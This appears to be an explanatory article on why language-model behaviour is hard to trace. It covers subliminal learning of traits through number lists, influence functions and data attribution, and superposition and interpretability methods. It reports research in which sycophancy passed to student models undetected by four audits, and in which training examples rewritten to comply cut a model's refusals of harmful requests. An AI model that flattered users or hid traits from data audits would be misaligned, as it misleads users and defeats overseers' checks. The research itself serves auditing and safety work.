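*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a smaller version of the experiment that shows why a shared starting point would help. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that serve no purpose. The teacher trains on digits, and its extra outputs change only because they share the network's earlier layers with the digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns only to imitate the teacher's extra outputs. It never sees a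 digit, a label, or the teacher's digit outputs. In another version, the student's inputs are random noise. The student still classifies digits far better than chance. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud's original work on small networks, the effect appeared even after a single update.

The mathematics is short. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each extra output changes when each weight changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the untrained student's by $J\Delta$. The student's first update is then proportional to the average of $J^{\top}J\Delta$ over the inputs, as Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, derives. To see whether this update points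 toward the teacher, multiply it by $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J^{\top}J\right]\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the first step moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at worst sideways, whatever the inputs are. If the student starts from other weights, its $J$ is a different matrix, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee doesn't hold. As in the two-weight example, the same data have different effects on models with different weights.

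### The dispute over its conditions

Several groups have since tried to establish when subliminal learning happens in language models, and they disagree. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to them, built from two thin matrices. The width of those matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief's group fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 10,000 number lists at many ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects faded at higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

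The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, Nief and colleagues used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT while fine-tuning Qwen on number lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves. The fine-tuned model named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three model families, but they offer a mechanism that makes the effect look less like an accident of one method. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, and a fixed shift of this kind is called a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they undid the student's shift in that direction, more than half of its new preference disappeared.

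This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of the 16 animals tested, most of those that transferred had steering vectors that changed an untrained model's stated favourite when added to it directly. Four animals whose vectors did not change the model's favourite did not transfer at all. Stein and Raidl hope for this sort of coarse regularity, although Blank and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain the whole effect.

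In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about what is necessary. They used small models whose full training histories are public, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters, so they could choose teachers and students that shared their initial weights, the order of their original training data, both, or neither. Each student's score was the probability it gave to the target animal. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference, and the table counts the students that scored higher than every control student.

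| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

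Even the results in the lower rows are well beyond chance. With different initial weights and a different data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while randomly shuffling the results would rarely produce more than 586. Tang and colleagues also got the effect in Pythia with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, without the adaptive step sizes that Blank's group had thought essential. Plain gradient descent worked once they used a much higher learning rate (the step size in the update rule).

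Tuning probably explains much of the disagreement. The best learning rate for LoRA changes with the rank, and full fine-tuning needs many more examples. When experiments on Qwen2.5 adjusted the learning rate for each rank and used hundreds of thousands of number lists, the preference transferred at every rank and under full fine-tuning.

So neither LoRA nor a shared starting point is necessary, and "artefact" is too strong. But Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile, and Cloud's warning about shared base models still holds as a rule of thumb, because transfer between different models is usually slight. Tang and colleagues found that their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the students' language ability. Most of their detailed experiments used very small models and preferences for animals, so it is hard to say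 how much of this applies to large commercial systems.

Tang and colleagues compared a single model at different stages of its original training. Some stages made good teachers and poor students, and others the reverse. The researchers gave each stage one number for its strength as a teacher and another for its strength as a student. Multiplying the two, with a correction for how close together the stages were, accounted for 90–97% of the variation in transfer between pairs of stages that they had not used to fit the numbers. Multiplication makes the interaction strong, since a student whose number is near zero learns almost nothing from even the best teacher, but the rule is still simple. Training can therefore involve many interactions and still have regularities that people can use, though nobody yet knows why a particular stage has the numbers it has.

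### Checking a model by reading its data

This makes it hard to vet a model by inspecting its training data. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), developers usually look at individual examples, often by giving a small sample to another language model to judge. That model will detect nothing wrong with lists of numbers. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the lists could not identify, better than chance, which ones went with a particular trait.

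Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects a more ordinary explanation, that the filters missed some meaningful references to the trait. A model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this idea by adding random noise to all or most of a model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the trait passed through meaningful associations, the noise should have blocked the transfer. Instead the transfer grew, by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma model and 1.3 in Meta's Llama. This result is hard to reconcile with Hickok's explanation, though it doesn't prove that meaning plays no part. The link between owls and certain numbers seems to be an accident of the particular weights, so a reader who doesn't have those weights can't recognise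 it.

For some models, analyzing the frequencies of numbers in the training data may reveal more than reading the data. Tang's group replaced each number in a teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only the overall frequencies. In Pythia, these scrambled lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In the OLMo models they produced only 5–36%, and earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. An auditor who could compare the Pythia data with lists from the unaltered model might therefore notice something unusual, but could not identify the animal involved from the frequencies alone.

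Developers also can't reliably tell from the teacher's trait which of the student's answers will change most. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on data from one teacher changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 related answers. A teacher with a preference for emerald raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, an answer other than the teacher's trait gained the most. An auditor who tested only for the trait in the teacher's prompt would often miss the largest change.

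Deleting a word from the training signal also does little to stop a model from learning to produce it. Madl trained student models to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next word, but left the name of a favoured company out of the loss, so the students never trained on it directly. Their probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of words that the model represents similarly to the name, and learning those raised the name's probability too.

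The methods that do work rely on the model, not on the data alone. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a technique that recovers a teacher's trait from its data by searching for a fitting prompt. The paper's own method identifies traits from the change in the student's weights, without the data. Hadley and Gultepe computed the gradients that number lists would produce in the original model and found traces of the teacher's trait before any training. This worked for teachers whose preference came from a steering vector, which is a rather special case.

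Madl's test for the digit classifier is the most successful forecast so far. It measures the angle between the student's first update and the change that training made in the teacher, so it doesn't require training the student. In a network with more than a quarter of a million weights, it ranked the amounts of transfer almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.95. This counts against the idea that the effects of training data are unpredictable in principle.

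In language models, however, none of the advance tests Madl tried was reliable enough to use. Scanning the finished student's vocabulary could still reveal a company name that had become suspiciously probable. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, was harder to detect, and four different audits in two model families failed to find it. It passed to students at about 0.63 of its strength in the teacher, even when Madl left the words that signal agreement and correction out of the loss. For such traits, Madl recommends controlling the source of the data, which in practice means recording which model wrote the data and how that model was trained.

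## Can a model's behaviour be traced to particular training examples?

A developer who knows where every training document came from may still not know which of them produced a particular answer. The direct way to find out is to remove a document, retrain the model from the start, and compare the two models. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining, and most methods that need less computation try to predict its result.

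Testing every document this way takes one full retraining per document, which rules it out for large models. The results are also noisy, because a new training run usually also changes the initial weights and the order of the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a test on a small network trained on data about concrete. Predictions of the effect of removing one example agreed well with the actual results only after averaging over many retrainings. With hundreds of retrainings, the correlation approached 0.9. A developer who retrains only once may be unable to tell a document's effect from chance.

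### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function predicts the result of leave-one-out retraining from the finished model alone. Koh and Liang used one to find their altered pictures of dogs and fish. The trick is to imagine turning an example's weight in the training data down gradually instead of deleting it. Let $\ell(z_i,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z_i$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and let there be $N$ examples. Give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises

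$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ cancels the example's share and so removes it. At a minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero, and it has to remain zero as $\epsilon$ changes. That condition determines how the best parameters move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Multiplying by $-1/N$, and by the gradient of whatever quantity $f$ the developer cares about, gives the influence function:

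$$f_{\text{without } z} - f_{\text{with } z} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ measures how the loss on the example changes as each parameter changes. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the training loss for each parameter changes as any other parameter changes. Its inverse converts the example's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move, given the opposing effect of the other examples. $\nabla f$ converts that movement into a change in $f$, such as the loss on a test question. The Hessian accounts for interactions between parameters, but it is also the hardest part to compute. For a model with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

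Neural networks break several of the assumptions behind this derivation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero. The derivation also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, but a network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Researchers can alter the Hessian to get around this, but the formula then no longer estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining. It estimates what *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls a "proximal" response, which is roughly how the model would react if it had to stay near its current parameters. The formula is also a straight-line approximation, so it is reliable only if removing the example is a small change.

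Another family of methods follows the training run update by update, so it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one update. They found that existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, although most developers use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier updates. At the lowest learning rates they tried, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with one billion parameters. At the highest learning rate, the corrected method reached only 0.28 on Llama. Errors also accumulate over the updates that follow an example, so the estimates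 are worst for examples seen early in a long run.

Even the approximations require a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that preparing a 70-billion-parameter model for attribution over 3.8 million training examples took 180 to 200 hours.

### Two near-duplicate documents

Researchers usually score a group of examples by adding up the influences of its members. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, explain that additive scores let researchers find the most influential group of a given size by taking the highest-scoring examples, instead of searching through an enormous number of combinations. However, these scores leave out every interaction between examples.

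A model with a single weight $w$ illustrates the problem. Its answer to a question is $w$, and the right answer is 1. Training minimises $\tfrac12 w^2$, a penalty that keeps the weight small, plus $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ for each document that states the right answer. Two documents state it in almost the same words. The loss on the question is also $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$.

| Documents in the training data | Weight after training | Loss on the question |
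|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| One | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.056 |

With both documents present, removing either one raises the loss by 0.069, because the other still supplies the answer. The two effects add up to 0.139, but removing both documents raises the loss by 0.444. Summing overestimates the effect of adding documents. The first one lowers the loss by 0.375, and twice that is 0.75, which is more than the entire loss with neither document. The influence function, calculated with both documents present, predicts a rise of 0.037 for removing each document, or 0.074 for the pair, which is even further below the actual rise.

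Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i)$ be the shift in the parameters due to example $i$, and let $H_f$ be the Hessian of $f$. Their estimate of the effect of removing a group $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top}\sum_{i\in S}u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$$

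The sum on the left is the usual additive score. Each term in the sum on the right is positive when two examples change the model in ways that affect $f$ similarly, and negative when their effects on $f$ oppose each other.

In the two-document model, the new term raises the estimate from 0.074 to 0.099, which is far below 0.444. The method still estimates the weight's movement with a straight line, which gives 0.22 instead of 0.67. Deleting all the evidence for an answer is too large a change for a straight-line estimate to be accurate.

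Heo and colleagues also work out when a pair is redundant and when it is complementary. For a classifier with two classes, the entry for examples $a$ and $b$ equals

$$(\sigma_a - y_a)(\sigma_b - y_b)\,\langle x_a, x_b\rangle_M$$

where $y$ is the label (0 or 1), $\sigma$ is the probability the model gives to label 1, and the last factor measures how similar the inputs are. The predicted probability is always above a label of 0 and below a label of 1. For similar inputs, the entry is therefore positive if the labels agree and negative if they differ. Two similar pictures of cats are redundant, while a cat and a dog that look alike are complementary, because together they show the classifier where the boundary lies. Heo and colleagues extend the result to deep networks with many classes.

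They then tested the estimate against retraining in six settings, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network, deliberately choosing groups of similar examples to remove. In all six, the pairwise term improved the rank correlation between predicted and true effects, by as much as 0.67. Rank correlation measures whether a method puts the groups in the right order, so a method can score well while badly underestimating the size of the effects, as happens in the two-document model.

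The correction also matters in practice. Heo and colleagues used influence scores to choose 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on the examples with the highest additive scores averaged 57.3 over seven tests, compared with 63.0 for models trained on randomly chosen examples. The examples at the top of an additive ranking tend to resemble each other. Adding the pairwise term to the scores raised the average to 66.9.

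Some effects depend on more than two training examples. If a question takes four facts from four documents, the model needs all four to answer it. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, trained small networks on different subsets of 24 groups of data, in a task that required chaining three relations. Their formula multiplies simple terms together, so it can describe an interaction among many groups with few numbers. Using results from 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, it predicted the results for unseen subsets with 89% less error than an additive formula, which sums each group's separate effect. But they had designed the task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the additive formula already explained 58% of the variation, and theirs explained 67%.

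### Recovering a grammar rule or a fact

Earlier studies of influence functions in language model pretraining mostly assumed that the high-scoring examples were the ones responsible for the model's behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test of this assumption. They chose a property, filtered out every sentence they could find in the corpus that had it, and trained two models from the same initial weights, one with those sentences and one without. If only the first model mastered the property, it presumably learned it from those sentences, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

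Four of the properties were grammatical:

- quantifiers after "there" ("there are few cars", but not "there are all cars")
- reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself", but not "herself")
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation

The others were facts that relate two entities, such as a country and its capital. For these, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mention both entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one, unless that entity was very common. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia for the facts.

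The filter worked well for grammar. In the largest models, accuracy fell to about chance or below for everything except quantifiers after "there". For words like "anymore", it fell from 86% to 54%. Facts were much harder to remove. For facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. Removing sentences about one fact sometimes helped the model with another. For example, once "Warsaw" was no longer a competing answer, the model could correctly pick Prague as the Czech capital. Sindlinger and colleagues ran the attribution test only on items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which left 52 facts for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

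They compared three approximations, which differ in how they treat the Hessian. GradSim leaves it out and compares the gradient of a training sentence with the gradient of the test sentence. TrackStar estimates it from how the gradients vary together. K-FAC builds it layer by layer from smaller matrices and is, in theory, the closest to the true Hessian. The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search formula that counts shared words, gives rare words more weight, and doesn't use the model.

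Each method ranked about five million sentences by how much more they favoured the correct test sentence than the incorrect one. For the largest models, the table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | Up to 51% | Lower |
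| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout. The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25 because the two test sentences differ only in the answer ("Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany"), so subtracting one score from the other leaves BM25 searching for only the word "France". BM25 did substantially better when it searched with the whole correct sentence.

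Many of the apparent misses were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive pronoun, but it may still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten examples mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Other misses were plainly unhelpful. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly because the scoring favoured very short texts.

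The design only works for properties that specific examples carry. If a model learns something from a combination of examples, none of which shows it alone, there are no specific examples to filter out. Sindlinger and colleagues chose grammar and facts because these seemed likely to be carried by specific examples, but they still concluded that interactions across examples played a considerable role. Grammar and facts are therefore probably favourable cases, and attribution could do worse on a diffuse trait such as tone. They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

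Repetition also makes the right documents harder to recover. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model invented functions that always return the same value, and varied how many documents described each one. When the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents recovered by TRAK, a popular method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share recovered by EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

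Much of this failure came from the methods themselves. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so once a model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it have almost no gradient. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Average recovery rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method, and was perfect in one setting with 50 documents per function.

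That is a real improvement, and it suggests that interactions don't explain every failure of attribution. But even if a method finds all 50 relevant documents, deleting any one of them would probably leave the model's answer unchanged.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

If attribution identifies causes, changing the high-scoring examples should change the behaviour. Rosser and Lee (2026) tested this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, using OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples to make it act as an assistant, and picked seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

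Removing the examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour generally reduced it no more than removing examples at random, except for refusals of harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the documents combine "valid" with a word like "feeling", yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already given the model an assistant's character, which almost any fine-tuning then brings out. If so, the effect of training on a coding problem depends on the parameters the model already has, and searching the fine-tuning data won't reveal where these behaviours come from.

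The same methods did better when the source of the behaviour was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones. Training on the mixture made a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then removed 6,000 examples in various ways.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
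|---|---|---|
| No removal | None | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 97% | 0.0% |

The influence function was barely better than chance, and the best method was to have another model read the data. This worked because the harm was visible in the text, a condition that subliminal learning does not meet.

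Kowal, Paulo and colleagues had more success with influence functions in *Concept Influence* (2026). They fine-tuned models on mixtures of ordinary and harmful data, and removing the examples with the highest influence scores consistently made the models less harmful. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model more harmful than one trained on the whole mixture. Ordinary influence functions often select training examples based on incidental content. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the ordinary method selected training data about legal terms and tax relief. To avoid this, their preferred method measures influence on an internal direction that represents a trait such as "evil".

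Kowal and colleagues' main experiments, like Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, involved a distinct batch of bad examples that the developer had just added. Attribution seems to work much better in such cases than for habits that are spread across the data or that the model already had, which helps reconcile these findings.

Influence functions most directly predict how a model changes when a training example is given more or less weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They ranked fine-tuning examples for four models by their influence on abstention (declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer). They then deleted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, or doubled their weight. Neither change reliably shifted abstention in the predicted direction, and sometimes the behaviour shifted the opposite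 way.

Rewriting the responses in those same examples worked much better. The models abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when the new responses gave an answer. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern for safety in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting either the examples that supposedly helped safety most or those that supposedly hurt it most gave 0.825. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples to comply with harmful requests cut the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples in the same way. On another set of harmful prompts, though, rewriting the chosen examples and rewriting random ones gave nearly the same result, 0.334 and 0.346.

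Rewriting the responses in training examples shows which examples a developer can edit to change a model's behaviour. It is weak evidence about what the original examples did, because a new response produces a different gradient and so has its own effect on the model.

### Origin, credit and fault

Text search and the improved gradient methods can now find training documents that make a given statement. To find out whether a model depends on a whole body of data, such as one publisher's archive, a developer can train a second model without it, ideally several times. This is realistic for fine-tuning and for small models, but very expensive for a large model trained from scratch. Current methods can suggest which of billions of documents might have influenced one answer from a large model, but they can't establish that a particular document did.

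Credit is harder to settle because it has to be divided into shares. Suppose two news agencies supplied the near-duplicate documents in the one-weight model. Leave-one-out retraining credits each agency with 0.069 of a total effect of 0.444, leaving most of the effect unassigned. Shapley values would give each agency 0.222, but computing them for a real model would require retraining it on a great many subsets of the data. The choice of method can therefore decide who gets paid. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods have failed to support it. Parties to a payment scheme would at least have to agree on the method before seeing the scores.

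Duplicates also make it hard to assign fault. If the two documents had contained a dangerous falsehood, removing either one would have undone only a small part of the damage, and each agency could truthfully say that the model would have learned the falsehood anyway. A developer can show much more convincingly that a distinct batch of data caused a harm by removing the batch, retraining, and finding that the harm disappears, as Rosser and Lee did with the financial advice. A habit like telling users that their feelings are valid may not come from any particular documents.

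## Why can't an explanation be read off the parameters?

When the training data don't explain an answer, a developer can examine the finished model, whose parameters contain everything a computer needs to produce that answer. A single parameter means little by itself. In the two-weight model, weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) gave the same output for every input. A neuron seems a better unit to study because it combines many weights into one number, and a researcher can collect the texts that make that number large. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a mention of a dog, the developer could name the neurons and use the weights between them to see which ideas promote which.

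According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron performs several functions that seem unrelated. The paper attributes this partly to superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a network representing more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A layer with two neurons has two dimensions, so it can represent two features at right angles, but a third feature has to overlap with the others.

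Suppose such a layer stores features A, B and C at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_A = (1,\ 0) \qquad w_B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad w_C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results.

| Features present | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
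|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A is fully present in every row, but its reading falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0. With all three features present, the activations are the same as with none. The neurons are no easier to interpret, since the first responds to all three features and the second to B and C.

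These readings are still additive. The reading of A is 1 if A is present, minus 0.5 for each of the others that is present. The interaction appears when the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero. The reading of A is then 1 with A alone, 0 with B alone, 0.5 with both and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5.

The same nonlinear rule makes the arrangement worthwhile. When A is the only feature present, the rule turns the readings 1, −0.5, −0.5 into 1, 0, 0, which is correct. Readings go wrong only when features appear together, which can be rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. Shi and colleagues describe a tighter case, with two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, the nonlinear rule recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear rule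 misses at least half of the variation in each.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't overlap, so a developer who finds their directions can read each one exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a given kind of reader can recover the features, rather than by what the neurons respond to.

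### When other parts make up for a missing one

A developer can remove a part and see what changes instead of trying to read it. This method, called ablation, works badly when other parts can do the same job.

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small. To complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to score "Mary" above "John". Three attention heads help write the right name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 on the model's internal score, and that removing all three heads reduces the lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. As with the two near-duplicate documents, testing each part alone underestimates its contribution.

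Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documented it between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many individual attention heads in later layers, though the repair was incomplete.

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one part at a time in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. To find backups, they first remove the main heads and then measure how much the importance of each remaining head increases. Given a documented backup and some other head, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads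 whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace. The method only works if the analyst already knows the main heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups lie dormant. They think that many of these parts push against the main signal all the time, and that ablation merely releases the opposition. To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. The models had to judge statements true or false, and one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the signal in those neurons, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. If a backup switches on when the signal fails, its contribution $E$ should stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found a straight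 line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is the portion of a part's contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons. Where the slope $\gamma$ is negative, the part opposes the main signal, so weakening that signal raises the part's contribution and looks like a repair. Across four models, 68 of the 81 parts that the main neurons could affect had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others to within about 9% of each part's range.

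One part's contribution still depends on another part, so this is an interaction, but a simple one. Its size can partly be read from the parameters. The better a part's input weights line up with what the main neurons write, the steeper its slope tends to be, with a rank correlation of 0.73. However, the weights did not show whether the slope was positive or negative. Ahmad and colleagues had also selected parts linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name-completion task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, all with negative slopes, so "dormant" seems to be the wrong word for at least some backups. Single ablations still understate the main heads' contributions, whether or not the backups are dormant.

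### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Since neurons mix features and ablations mislead, many researchers translate the model into other units before they try to explain it.

A sparse autoencoder translates the activations at one point in the model. Researchers train a small extra network to turn the activations $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and then to rebuild the activations from that list:

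$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, but also requires most entries of $f$ to be zero. For the layer with two neurons, the ideal list would have three entries, one for each feature. Researchers then name an entry by looking at the texts that make it large. Anthropic's researchers extracted features this way from a one-layer model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, according to the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

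The method leaves an error, $x - \hat{x}$, and describes only what is in the activations, not how the model computed it. A good score also doesn't guarantee that the features are the model's own. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values, and it scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard tests.

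Language models have MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers between their layers of attention heads. These MLP layers process the information at each token and contain the neurons discussed so far. A transcoder uses a sparse list of features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

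In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% on the small model with 10 million features, and 21.7% on Haiku even with 30 million. When they replaced all the small model's MLP layers with the features, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

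### Attribution graphs

A replacement that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore patch it for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each token to each other token.
2. They run the transcoder on the same activations and add an "error node" wherever its output differs from that of the real MLP layer.
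3. They hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the activations between layers.
4. They compute how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. They discard the minor contributions and group similar features by hand.

The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

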